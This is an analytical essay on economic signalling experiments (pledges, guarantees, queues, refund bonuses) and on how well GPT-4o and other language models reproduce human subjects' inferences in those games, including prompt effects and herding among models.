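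The programs also fixed how often each type pledged, so the experimenter has a correct posterior to compare with people's choices. The same setup could test a language model in either role without changing the program.

This control has drawbacks. Guerra and colleagues told participants that the program always made rational choices, had no memory and did not learn, but not what rule it followed. Participants had to work out what a rational defendant would do, or learn it from the results, and some may have doubted that a program's pledge meant anything. The experiment had no human partners for comparison, so it can't show how much using programs affected the results.

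### Who made the pledge

The programs followed an equilibrium in which the low-damage type offers 20 points and the high-damage type offers 120, each equal to what a trial against that type is worth. If plaintiffs always accepted 20, high-damage defendants would offer it too, so plaintiffs have to refuse it often enough to make copying pointless. Without a pledge they can accept it 37.5% of the time. A high-damage defendant who offers 20 then pays on average:

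0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 180 = 120

That is no better than offering 120 openly. When the low offer comes with a pledge, a copier who goes to trial pays 330, so plaintiffs can safely accept it 67.7% of the time.

Human defendants were much less consistent than this. Low-damage defendants pledged 31.8% of the time and high-damage defendants 24.0%. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so a pledge is weak evidence of low damage. It should raise a plaintiff's estimate of the chance of the low-damage type from 33% to 40%, and lower the value of a trial from 86.67 points to about 80. A plaintiff who took a pledge from these defendants as proof would have greatly overestimated the chance of low damage.

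The incentives may explain part of this. For a low-damage defendant offering 20, a pledge cut the expected bill only from 57.5 points to 55.5. The most common offer from low-damage defendants was 50, where a pledge raised the expected bill from about 66 to 70. Many of the 68% who didn't pledge were therefore making the right choice for the offer they had in mind. Those who did pledge offered 52 on average, a level at which a pledge no longer lowered the bill. High-damage defendants as a group earned slightly less when the pledge was available, 219 points against 224. Guerra and colleagues trace most of the loss to people who combined a pledge with an offer between 81 and 119, which the program always refused.

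With the pledge available, trials fell from 54% to 45% of cases for low-damage defendants and from 30% to 26% for high-damage ones. Guerra and colleagues count this as support for the theory, but the plaintiff in all these cases was a program instructed to accept pledged offers more often. The lower trial rates show that some people used the pledge. The two groups of human plaintiffs test whether people can interpret one.

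### How people read it

Human plaintiffs saw only two kinds of offer: 20 points from the low-damage program and 120 from the high-damage one. Where the pledge was available, all the 20-point offers included it, and none of the 120-point offers did.

| Offer | Accepted, no pledge available | Accepted, pledge available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 13.9% | 19.4% (with pledge) |
| 120 points | 92% | 86% (without pledge) |

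The pledge raised people's willingness to take the low offer by about five and a half percentage points, while the theory had predicted a rise of 30. In the journal version, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2026) describe the effects as "generally smaller than expected".

The pledge also didn't reduce how often human plaintiffs went to trial. With it, they refused more offers of 120 points and accepted more offers of 20, but two-thirds of the offers were for 120, so the extra refusals outweighed the extra acceptances. Weighting the rates in the table by how often each offer was made gives a trial rate of about 34% without the pledge and 36% with it.

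These results don't show that four plaintiffs in five couldn't interpret the pledge, because an offer of 20 is exactly what a trial against the low-damage type is worth. A plaintiff who fully understood the pledge had no reason to prefer accepting, and one with even a slight doubt should have refused. The 67.7% benchmark is the rate that makes copying pointless for high-damage defendants, and no individual plaintiff earns more by matching it. Average earnings were almost the same in the two groups, at 116 and 117 points.

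An offer of 50 would have been a better test, provided both types had to make it. A plaintiff who inferred nothing would lose about 37 points on average by accepting it, and one who was sure of the low-damage type would lose 30 by refusing. Here the size of the offer already identified the type to anyone who had worked out the program's behavior, with or without a pledge. Acceptance of low offers rose in the later rounds in both groups, perhaps because people noticed that trials after a low offer brought in only 20 points.

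The small effect that remains is probably inference, since the pledge paid the plaintiff nothing. But the experiment had no condition that assigned the pledge by chance, as the refund-bonus experiment did with the bonus. A pledge might make an offer look more serious even to a plaintiff who has not thought about types. A plaintiff who likes the idea of a donation to research also has a reason to go to trial, which would work against the effect. Some participants may have been inattentive, since the study was online, took about 13 minutes and paid £1.62 on average. The results held when Guerra and colleagues dropped participants who had failed comprehension and attention checks, although that removed about half the sample.

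### Reading meaning into silence

The fall in acceptance of the high offer, from 92% to 86%, is the more surprising result, because the offer was the same 120 points in both groups. The only difference was that in one group the defendant could have made a pledge and hadn't. Guerra and colleagues call this "signaling by omission" and suggest that plaintiffs held the missing pledge against the defendant.

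Economists have an old argument for treating silence as bad news. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who can say anything true about the contents at no cost but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, they should expect a box with no label to be empty. Buyers can work this out without having seen any previous boxes, by asking what a seller with more apples would have done. In Spence's warranty model, by contrast, they have to know how warranties and quality are related in the market.

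The argument is weaker for a pledge because pledging is risky, and a defendant with a strong case may reasonably decide against it. Among the human defendants, 68% of low-damage types made no pledge, compared with 76% of high-damage types. A missing pledge from a human defendant should therefore raise the probability of the high-damage type only from 67% to 69%. Among the programs, however, low-damage defendants always pledged, so a plaintiff could correctly conclude from a missing pledge that the defendant was the high-damage type.

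However, the conclusion doesn't justify refusing the offer. A trial is never worth more than 120 points, so it can't be better than an offer of 120, whatever the plaintiff believes about the defendant. A plaintiff who is certain the defendant is the high-damage type breaks even by refusing, and one who is less certain loses a little on average. If the offer had been 100, refusing would have been correct for anyone more than 80% sure of the high-damage type. The inference itself was sound, and refusing 120 lost no points against these programs.

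Better inference could by itself produce the extra refusals, without any wish to punish the defendant. A plaintiff who has inferred nothing values a trial at 86.67 points and should find an offer of 120 clearly better. One who has correctly inferred the high-damage type values a trial at 120 and has no reason to prefer either option. People who choose a little carelessly will refuse more often when the two options look equal. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from resentment, or show how much the silence revealed beyond what the size of the offer already did.

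### When a promise works through trust

The pledge was binding, since a defendant who lost at trial could not keep the donation. In *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, Andreoni tested what happens when senders can break their promises. A buyer and a seller each start with 100 cents. The buyer passes any part of their own money to the seller, the experimenter triples it, and the seller returns as much or as little as they like. A selfish seller would return nothing. The hidden fact is the seller's honesty, not the quality of a product.

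A money-back guarantee lets a dissatisfied buyer cancel the deal, which puts both players back at 100 cents. Andreoni ran four versions of the game, each with 40 students who played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice.

| Version of the game | Buyer passes (cents) | Seller returns (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee possible | 45 | 41 |
| Guarantee compulsory and enforced | 72 | 113 |
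| Enforced if offered: seller offers it (74%) | 82 | 110 |
| Enforced if offered: seller doesn't | 15 | 2 |
| Not enforced: seller offers it (81%) | 56 | 73 |
| Not enforced: seller doesn't | 27 | 14 |

The enforced guarantee worked very well, but its success doesn't show whether buyers inferred anything about the seller. A buyer who can always get their money back has good reason to pass more of it, whatever they think of the seller.

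The sellers who *declined* to offer an enforced guarantee provide a much better test of whether people draw conclusions from a missing signal. A buyer facing one of them had the same options and payoffs as a buyer in the game where no guarantee was possible, yet passed 15 cents, compared with 45 in that game. Only the seller's refusal can explain the gap, and buyers were right to trust these sellers less, because they returned almost nothing. This is stronger evidence than the six-point drop in the pledge experiment, and Andreoni's buyers also had money at stake.

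When nobody enforced the guarantee, it was close to cheap talk. Sellers granted only seven of the 40 refunds buyers requested, so the promise of a refund was nearly worthless. But buyers could still have learned something about a seller from the offer. Sellers who made it returned more on average than buyers had passed to them, while sellers in the game without guarantees returned less. Andreoni calculates that a buyer who passed all 100 cents to every seller with an unenforced guarantee would have ended up with 128 on average. Buyers didn't recognize this and passed these sellers 56 cents, which is not significantly more than the 45 they passed when no guarantee was possible.

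Andreoni's explanation is that many people dislike lying or letting others down. Making a false promise would bother them but not a less scrupulous seller, and this difference plays the same role as expected repair bills do for a warranty. Two sellers never offered the unenforced guarantee. Buyers passed them money 11 times, and they returned some of it once. Andreoni calls them "honest thieves", people willing to keep the money but not to lie about it. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Building trust with buyers* (2018), Andreoni paraphrases their attitude as "Don't trust me. If you do, shame on you."

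The experiment leaves open whether honest people chose to offer the guarantee or whether offering it made people behave better. Andreoni suggests a version in which every seller must offer the guarantee but may break it, which would help separate the two explanations. In the last five rounds, the link between offering the guarantee and returning more money was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Andreoni thinks less generous sellers had noticed that the guarantee brought in more money and had started to offer it too.

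An unenforced guarantee is a poor benchmark for a receiver's reasoning. How much a buyer should believe it depends on both the payoffs and how many sellers mind breaking their word. A buyer who ignores the guarantee may understand signalling but have a low opinion of sellers.

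## Language models inferring quality from a queue

Someone who makes a pledge or promises a bonus expects others to draw conclusions from it. People also reveal what they know unintentionally. A diner choosing between a busy restaurant and an empty one may pick the busy one, guessing that some of its customers know the food. Those customers only came to eat, but they would have been less willing to wait for a table if the food were bad, so the queue is evidence of its quality.

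Kremer and Debo (2016), in *Inferring Quality from Wait Time*, tested this in a laboratory game. Four players decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. The first buyer waits one unit of time, and each later buyer waits one unit longer than the previous buyer. A player who declines keeps a starting sum of $4, while a buyer ends up with the $4 plus the product's value, minus $1 for each unit of waiting. In one condition nobody knows the value, and in the other each player has a 50% chance of learning it before deciding.

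The informed players are the senders here, though they aren't trying to communicate anything. The reasoning is simpler than in the refund-bonus game because an uninformed player only has to work out what an informed player would have done, without considering what that player wanted others to believe.

### What a queue is worth knowing

The calculation is easiest for an uninformed player who knows they are second. Assume that an uninformed first player would buy, since buying is worth $4.75 on average ($4 plus $1.75 minus $1). An informed first player buys only if the product is worth $3.50. So the first player always buys a high-value product and buys a low-value one half the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of two. If the first player bought, the chance of high value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and buying at a wait of two is worth:

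4 + 2/3 × 3.50 − 2 = $4.33

The second player should therefore buy. A player who ignores the queue keeps the probability at 1/2, expects $3.75 from buying, and declines. If the first player did not buy, that player must have known the product was worthless. Buying would then leave the second player with $3, but a player who ignores the queue expects $4.75 and buys.

In the experiment, players saw the wait but not their place in the order, so an empty queue could mean that they were first. If uninformed players buy when the queue is empty, as before, only the first player finds it empty when the product is high-value. When the product is low-value, the queue stays empty as long as everyone so far has been informed, so the second, third and fourth players find it empty one-half, one-quarter and one-eighth of the time. An empty queue is then 1.875 times as likely with a low-value product, and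 the chance of high value falls to about 35%. The table extends the calculation to longer waits, assuming that uninformed players decline at a wait of two.

| Wait | Chance of high value | Value of buying | Value to a player who ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $4.22 | $4.75 |
| 2 | 45% | $3.58 | $3.75 |
| 3 | 100% | $4.50 | $2.75 |
| 4 | 100% | $3.50 | $1.75 |

A wait of three proves high value because only an informed player would have bought at a wait of two. An uninformed player who cares only about average earnings should buy at a wait of one or three and decline at two or four. If all uninformed players do this, none can gain by changing.

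Such a player buys from an empty queue in both conditions. When informed players are present, the advantage of buying falls from 75 cents to 22, which may be enough to put off people who dislike risk or choose a little carelessly, but someone who keeps buying may still have made the inference.

### How people responded

When no players were informed, students in the original experiment bought from an empty queue 95% of the time. When half the players were informed, uninformed students did so 68% of the time. Kremer and Debo call this drop the "empty restaurant syndrome" and found that relatively few informed players are enough to produce it.

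*Replication Report for "Inferring Quality from Wait Time"* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) describes two repeats of the experiment. The rate fell from 95% to 80% among 100 students in South Carolina, and from 94% to 68% among 104 in Michigan. The replicators also tested whether a long wait put people off less when some players were informed. The original test would have counted any difference between the conditions as a success, even one unlike the first result, so they devised a stricter one. The results from both groups met it, though the effect was much weaker in South Carolina.

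People may have had some help inferring quality from wait times, because the instructions, according to Davis and colleagues, described a game in which "wait times can be a signal of quality information".

### Three prompts for GPT-4o

Kong and colleagues used the queue as their main test of whether language models can stand in for human subjects. They tested GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) with three versions of the prompt.

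- The baseline prompt contained the instructions for human players, lightly adapted, and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the decision.
- The context formation prompt added a description of both experimental conditions and told the model which one it was in.
- The third prompt added context navigation, an instruction in each round to start from an initial belief, consider "what the observable cue suggests", update the belief and then decide.

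Kong and colleagues simulated 208 groups of four with no informed players and 442 with two, to match the number of group decisions in the original experiment. Each group considered only one product, and the simulated players had no memory of other groups. A model therefore could not learn from experience that long queues were worth joining, as a human player might over 26 rounds. Kong and colleagues justify the change by noting that the students in the original experiment showed little sign of learning.

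Two regression coefficients measure the results. The first shows how the presence of informed players changes uninformed players' willingness to buy when the queue is empty, and should be negative if the uninformed players behave like people. The second shows how the presence of informed players changes the effect of each extra unit of waiting, and should be positive, because a long wait deters players less when it may also be a sign of quality.

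| Players | Empty-queue coefficient | Waiting coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Students, original experiment | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| Students, South Carolina | −0.84 | 0.22 |
| Students, Michigan | −1.09 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, context formation | −0.77 | No estimate possible |
| GPT-4o, context formation and navigation | −0.42 | 1.60 |

With the baseline prompt, both coefficients had the wrong sign. The reasoning traces, in which the model set out its steps before answering, show why. Simulated players in both conditions used the rule "EV = 4 – wait time + 1.75", where EV is the expected value of buying and 1.75 is the product's average value before anyone has seen a queue. The rule favors buying only when the wait is one. It is correct when no players are informed, but it is the mistake described above when some are. GPT-4o did the arithmetic correctly but never used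 the queue to update the 1.75.

Describing the conditions made GPT-4o buy less often from an empty queue when some players were informed, as people do. But at longer waits it stopped buying altogether in both conditions, so there was no variation from which to estimate the second coefficient. The traces still contained the same rule, but uninformed players now mentioned their lack of information and became more cautious. That is a reasonable reaction to learning that others know more, but it doesn't require thinking about what those others did. To infer quality from the queue, the model would have had to consider what an informed player would do with a bad product and connect that to the empty queue, which it did not do and the prompt did not ask it to do.

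The first coefficient is therefore a poor test of inference on its own, since caution can produce the same result. The second is a better test because believing that earlier buyers knew something gives a player a reason to join a long queue, and caution does not.

Both coefficients had the right sign only with the third prompt, which nearly states the inference. Earlier buyers' decisions then appeared in the traces as evidence about quality. Three newer models also passed both tests with this prompt.

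Passing required only the right sign and statistical significance, and GPT-4o's effect sizes were less like people's. At the students' starting rate of 95%, a coefficient of −1.14 lowers buying to about 69%, while −0.42 would lower it only to about 89%. But the model's response to long waits was nearly twice as strong as in the original experiment and seven times as strong as in South Carolina. The human samples vary considerably, so they don't set an exact target for a model, but GPT-4o fell outside their range on both measures.

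### Could the model have remembered the result?

Kremer and Debo's paper had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have reproduced the finding from its training data without inferring anything.

Kong and colleagues reply that if memory alone explained the success, the baseline prompt should have succeeded too, since it used the same model. Its failure shows that GPT-4o did not reproduce the result from memory every time it was given the game. But a model may recall a result only when given certain prompts. The two longer prompts use the research labels for the conditions, "Q00" and "Q50", and the navigation prompt hints at the mechanism that the original paper proposed. Together these might help a model recall what the subjects did. The labels alone were not enough, because the context formation prompt contained them and still produced no buying at longer waits.

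A better check would change the game so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose informed players earned a commission for buying worthless products and nothing for buying good ones. A long queue would then suggest that the product is worthless, but a model relying on the published result would still join it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that all their test cases may appear in training data, and recommend the method for new experiments, where memorization is impossible.

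### Other models in the same queue

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran the queue game on 11 models, none of them a dedicated reasoning model. The game was the only one of their nine experiments in which no model reproduced all the human findings.

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 and the larger versions of Qwen treated a long queue as a sign of high quality. When some players were informed, DeepSeek's rate of buying at a wait of three rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, and that of one Qwen model rose from 1.0% to 51.4%. Caution can't explain these increases. But both models bought from an empty queue nearly 100% of the time whether or not any players were informed, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they failed to recognize an empty queue as a sign of low quality. That conclusion seems too strong, because buying from an empty queue is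 still worth slightly more on average than declining, so a player who fully understood the sign might also have bought.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. They rarely bought at longer waits whether or not some players were informed, but they bought from an empty queue much less often when some were. GPT-4's rate fell from 100% to 11.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understood what an empty restaurant implies about quality. The same choices could equally come from the caution that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-4o's traces. GPT-3.5 bought from an empty queue only 37% of the time even when nobody was informed and buying was clearly the better bet, so something besides inference was reducing its purchases.

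How much a receiver can learn from a queue also depends on how well the informed players choose. An informed player only has to compare two sums of money, yet the smallest model, LLaMA-3B, chose correctly just 39% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner would have learned little from queues of such players. An experimenter who wants to test the receiver should therefore script the informed players, as Guerra and colleagues did with their defendants, or at least check their choices separately.

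When Zhang and colleagues asked LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before choosing, its choices in the queue game became less like people's.

### When players copy other copiers

A queue is weaker evidence of quality when uninformed players join it because others have. If every uninformed player bought at any wait up to three, a wait of three would no longer prove that the value was high. The chance of high value would be about 62%, and buying would be worth only $3.15. DeepSeek's tendency to buy when queues were long may therefore have been a mistake, depending on how many of the buyers ahead were also guessing.

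In the extreme case, people stop using their own information, which economists call an information cascade. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) illustrates it with three people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, each with a private hint about its worth. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should too, even if her own hint is unfavorable, because their choices outweigh it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, and everyone after her is in the same position. A good reasoner therefore has to know both when to copy and which earlier choices contain no new information.

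Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models learn from others' choices, using a trading game that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. An asset turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In the first version, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so traders should simply follow their own signals. The professionals did so in 46% of decisions and the models, on average, in 61%.

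In the second version, news about the asset may or may not have arrived. Whoever sets the price can't tell whether it has, and assumes that each trade has a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader. Informed traders know that the chance is 95%. The price therefore moves too little after each trade, and traders can profit by following the crowd against their own signals. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time. They never followed the crowd, although it was the right choice in 37% of their decisions.

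In one trace that shows the error clearly, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its private signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, and it should have bought either way. As with GPT-4o's 1.75 in the queue, the arithmetic was right but used only the private signal and left out other people's choices.

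Hansen and Lee suggest that traders who herd less could make markets calmer. That may be true, but in this game the models avoided herding because they overlooked information that would have earned them money. The professionals did little better, taking only about a tenth of their chances to herd profitably. With extra guidance on making optimal decisions, the models took more than half of theirs.

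Another variation suggests that the models' apparent discipline depended partly on the colors' usual associations. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals 99% of the time. This fell to 51% when the colors were swapped, and in a quarter of decisions they traded the wrong way on both signals.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) makes the cascade game easier by stating how accurate each source of information is. The model gets one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. In the medical version, the clue and every adviser are right two-thirds of the time, so if the advisers judge independently, one who disagrees with the clue cancels it and two should reverse the model's answer. The stated accuracies show that the advisers' choices are informative, which the model has to infer for itself in the queue.

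Models do sometimes respond to what others choose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of simulated listeners choose four of 48 songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. The songs were newly generated, so their popularity could not have been in any model's training data. Only some populations saw how many recommendations each song already had.

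Those counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices far more than in the human experiment on which the study was based. On the study's measure, the shift was about nine times as large when songs appeared in random order and four times as large when the most popular came first. With the most popular first, the choices of the first 30 listeners predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to real songs and the models read lyrics. The task also has no correct posterior, since listeners may have different tastes. But a song's early lead reflected only a handful of choices, and much of its later lead came from listeners who were following the count.

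Language models thus disregarded other traders but followed other listeners, plausibly because they relied on the information that each prompt made easy to use. The trading game gave a signal accuracy that could be used directly in an expected-value calculation, while popularity counts were one of the few things that distinguished the unfamiliar titles in a list. A model could respond in either way without inferring what the earlier players had known.

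More capable models followed the crowd less in the song experiment, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most popular songs appeared first. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for models that assess applications one after another. The larger models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. The paper attributes this to capable models writing more authoritative justifications, which later models find harder to reject. Listeners in the song experiment saw only counts, without any justifications for earlier choices.

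## Language models in the refund-bonus game

In the refund-bonus game, the inventor acts to influence the investors who choose later, which no player did in the queue, trading or song experiments. An investor therefore has to work out what the inventor hopes to gain by offering the bonus, and the inventor has to predict how investors will interpret the offer. Kong and colleagues ran this game on GPT-4o after the queue game, with the model playing both roles.

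With the same instructions as the students, GPT-4o produced the opposite result. Good inventions got funding less often when inventors could choose whether to offer the bonus than when it was assigned at random. The effect was in the same direction as the students' only when the model was instructed to apply Bayes' rule.

### How the simulation differed from the experiment

Kong and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 12 in each condition, and each simulated subject played eight rounds. The human experiment had eight groups in the endogenous condition and six in the other, and each subject played 40 rounds. A group of 12 handles six inventions per round, so each simulated condition had 1,920 inventions, of which about 820 should be good. The students in the endogenous condition also played with 1,920.

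More groups make the statistical test more sensitive, but the shorter runs make the comparison with people less direct. Cason and colleagues gave the students practice rounds and an eight-question quiz that paid a dollar per correct answer. Over the 40 bonus rounds, the students became less willing to back inventions without a bonus. The human averages therefore reflect a good deal of experience, so the fairest comparison for eight simulated rounds would have been the students' first eight.

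Kong and colleagues used the same three kinds of prompt as in the queue game. The context-formation prompt again described both conditions, whereas each student had read only about their own. For the context-navigation prompt, they gave more specific instructions this time, telling the model to "explicitly state priors, likelihoods, compute the posterior via Bayes' rule" and then compare the expected values of both actions.

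### What the test statistics mean

Kong and colleagues judged success only by comparing the funding of good inventions in the two conditions. They used a rank-sum test, which ranks the results from both conditions together and checks whether one condition's results tend to rank higher. A positive z means the endogenous condition did better, as it did among people. Chance rarely produces a z above 2 or below -2.

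| Subjects | z | Pairings won by the endogenous group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.10 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, baseline | −4.27 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, context formation | −5.06 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, context formation and navigation | 2.45 | 66% |

The value of z depends on the number of groups as well as the size of the effect, so a z of 2.45 does not show an effect nearly as large as the students' 3.10. Every endogenous group of students beat every random group, in all 48 pairings. This gives a z of 3.10, the highest possible with eight groups in one condition and six in the other. With 40 groups in each condition, the same result would give 7.70.

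The last column of the table converts each z into a share of pairings won, counting ties as half a win and assuming that Kong and colleagues compared group averages, as Cason and colleagues did. In GPT-4o's successful run, this share was above half but well below the students' 100%. Group averages are noisier when each group plays only eight rounds, but a difference as large as the students' should still have given a z above 6.

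If the test instead treated each invention as a separate observation, a z of 2.45 implies a gap of at most about six percentage points, compared with 28 among the students. Either way, GPT-4o showed an effect in the same direction as the human result, but much weaker. Kong and colleagues report only the test statistics for these runs, not the funding rates, so the exact gap is unknown.

### Why the result reversed

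Kong and colleagues explain the reversal from the reasoning traces. Their account has four steps.

1. Inventors noticed that good inventions never produce negative reports, and concluded that these would attract investors without a bonus.
2. They saw the bonus mainly as a possible cost, so they rarely offered it.
3. Investors liked the bonus but treated it as extra money, whether an inventor or chance had decided on it.
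4. In the random condition, chance gave a bonus to half the good inventions, which was more than inventors gave them in the endogenous condition. Good inventions in the random condition therefore carried more bonuses and got more funding.

The students' figures show how strong this effect can be. Investors learn nothing from a random bonus, so the students' response to it is a reasonable stand-in for that of investors who see only extra money. The students funded 29.2% of good inventions with a random bonus and 6.5% of those without one. When inventors chose whether to offer the bonus, the students funded 61.6% of good inventions with it and 7.6% of those without it. The table combines these rates with different assumptions about how often inventors offer the bonus.

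| Good inventions carrying a bonus | Funded if investors see extra money | Funded if investors respond as students did to chosen bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 34.6% |
| 70% | 22.4% | 45.4% |
| 100% | 29.2% | 61.6% |

The baseline is the 17.5% of good inventions that students funded in the random condition. Investors who see the bonus only as extra money fund less than this when inventors offer it for 20% of good inventions, and well over this when inventors offer it for 70%. With such investors, the sign of z depends entirely on the inventors' choices about offering the bonus.

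This is a serious weakness in the test, because a model could pass without any investor inferring anything about quality, provided its inventors offered the bonus often enough. A model whose investors read the bonus as well as the students did could still fail if its inventors offered it for only one good invention in ten. The funding rate suited Cason and colleagues because they wanted to know whether the bonus helps a market fund good projects, and they also reported the inventors' offers and the investors' choices separately. Anyone testing whether a model can read a signal needs those two sets of figures.

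### The inventors' error

The instructions say that good inventions never generate negative reports, so the inventors were right to infer this, although Kong and colleagues say they did so "incorrectly". The inventors' mistake was to conclude that investors would therefore back a good invention. An investor who has seen no report still has only even odds of facing a good invention, which is not enough to justify investing. The inventors knew that their invention was good and reasoned as if investors could learn this from the missing report.

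How much this error costs an inventor depends on the investors. Suppose two investors decide independently and back an invention 59% of the time with a bonus and 25% without, as the students did when the bonus was assigned by chance. An inventor with a good invention then makes about 22 cents on average by offering the bonus and 12 cents by withholding it. At the rates for chosen bonuses, 79% and 23%, the inventor makes 92 cents by offering it and 11 cents by withholding it. Offering the bonus therefore earns about 80 cents more than withholding it when investors read it as a signal, but only about 10 cents more when they see it just as extra money. If investors back inventions with a bonus half the time or less, offering one doesn't pay.

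The inventors played by GPT-4o may therefore have lost little by withholding the bonus from investors also played by GPT-4o, even though their reason for doing so was wrong. Cason and colleagues point out that the game has equilibria in which nobody invests and both types make the same choice about the bonus, including one where neither offers it. Players who never use the bonus may be acting rationally, since each may correctly expect the others not to respond to it.

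### The investors' error

In the random condition the bonus is only extra money, so treating it as extra money is correct. The students liked the money too, but they responded more strongly when an inventor had chosen the bonus. GPT-4o's investors treated the bonus as extra money in both conditions, which is an extreme form of cursedness.

The extra money is also a poor reason to invest, since a lone investor who collects it still gets less than the safe option pays. According to Kong and colleagues, the investors compared the payoffs listed in the instructions without weighing them by how likely each was. An investor who reasons this way can choose to invest because of the bonus without working out what it is worth, so the traces suggest that the investors mishandled the payoffs as well as missing the signal.

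The inference the investors should have drawn is harder to determine, because it depends on how often GPT-4o's inventors offered the bonus for bad inventions, which Kong and colleagues don't report. If the inventors offered it for 10% of good inventions and 5% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio is two, and an investor who sees the bonus and no negative report should put the chance of a good invention at 67%. If the rate for good inventions is still 10%, a 10% rate for bad ones would make the bonus uninformative and leave the chance at 50%, while a 20% rate would lower it to 33%.

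The last case is plausible. An inventor who believes that good inventions attract investors by themselves might think a bonus is more useful when the invention is bad. The investors would then have been right not to take the bonus as a sign of quality, but only by luck, since the traces contain no attempt to work out which inventors would offer it. When one model plays both roles, its mistakes as the inventor change how it should interpret the bonus as the investor.

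### Which inventions the test counted

Kong and colleagues' description of their test does not quite fit their explanation of the result. They write that they compared funding for good inventions that offered a refund bonus, but they explain the result by saying that good inventions had a bonus less often in the endogenous condition. If the test left out inventions without a bonus, their number wouldn't affect the result. And if investors responded to every bonus the same way, good inventions with a bonus should have done equally well in both conditions, giving a z near zero instead of −4.27.

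Most likely, the test covered all good inventions and the description is loosely worded. Kong and colleagues refer to good inventions in general when they discuss the results. The human benchmark also supports this reading. A z of 3.10 requires every endogenous group to beat every random group, and Cason and colleagues report that result for all good inventions, with and without a bonus.

If the description is accurate, something else must have caused the reversal. Investors may have been warier of bonuses that inventors had chosen, which would contradict the account of the traces. Or the test may have scored groups as zero when no good invention had a bonus, which would lower the endogenous results even if investors treated every bonus alike. A simulated group would have had about 21 good inventions, so if inventors offered a bonus for only 5% of them, about a third of the groups would have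 had no good invention with a bonus. Publishing the offer rates and funding rates for each condition would settle the question.

### How much of the inference the prompt supplies

GPT-4o passed only with the navigation prompt, which contains much of the reasoning the game is meant to test. The prompt has investors state likelihoods, so they must ask how probable a bonus would be if the invention were good and if it were bad. An investor who asks this is already starting to treat the bonus as evidence. In the other two runs, GPT-4o's investors had the same facts about the game but, judging by the traces, never asked that question. Passing with the prompt is evidence that GPT-4o can follow the procedure when told to, but not that it would think to do so on its own.

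The prompt doesn't mention the bonus or suggest that a bonus is good news, and its wording was the same in both conditions. In the random condition the two likelihoods are equal, so an investor who follows the instruction correctly should conclude that the bonus is uninformative. If the prompt had merely made investors favor all bonuses, it would have raised funding in the random condition too.

That defense is weaker because the prompt also went to inventors, whose choices affect the result too. An inventor who compares expected values, instead of looking only at what the bonus might cost, has more reason to offer it, and more offers alone could turn z positive. This is consistent with the traces, in which Kong and colleagues report that inventors began to treat the bonus as a way to influence investors and both sides began to weigh payoffs by their probabilities. Neither change requires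 investors to infer quality from the bonus, since an inventor can try to influence them with money alone, and an investor can calculate an expected payoff without revising the chance that the invention is good. The traces from the queue game are better evidence of such inference, because simulated buyers cited earlier purchases as signs of quality.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. An investor who did the calculation correctly would never invest in the random condition, because the chance of a good invention stays at 50% there. Almost any funding in the endogenous condition would then have ranked its groups above the random ones, and z would have been close to its maximum. A z of 2.45 means that the two conditions overlapped considerably, so either many investors invested in the random condition anyway or many endogenous groups funded very few good inventions. GPT-4o was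 told to reason like an economist's ideal investor, but its groups resembled neither ideal investors nor the students.

Kong and colleagues would answer that they aim to reproduce human behavior, and that the navigation prompt gives the model the reasoning people use in the task. For a published experiment, they take that reasoning from the study's theory. But the theory describes how investors would behave in equilibrium, and the students often did something else, such as backing random bonuses. Nothing in the student data indicates that the students stated priors and computed posteriors.

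The problem is greater for new experiments, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers usually run a new experiment to find out whether people reason in a certain way, so a prompt that prescribes the reasoning would assume the answer. Kong and colleagues suggest basing the prompt on pilot studies in which people think aloud, and revising it as results come in. They also allow basing it on the proposed theory, which would bring the problem back. For example, if a researcher wants to know whether backers would understand a new kind of guarantee, a model told to update on it by Bayes' rule will tend to respond as if they do.

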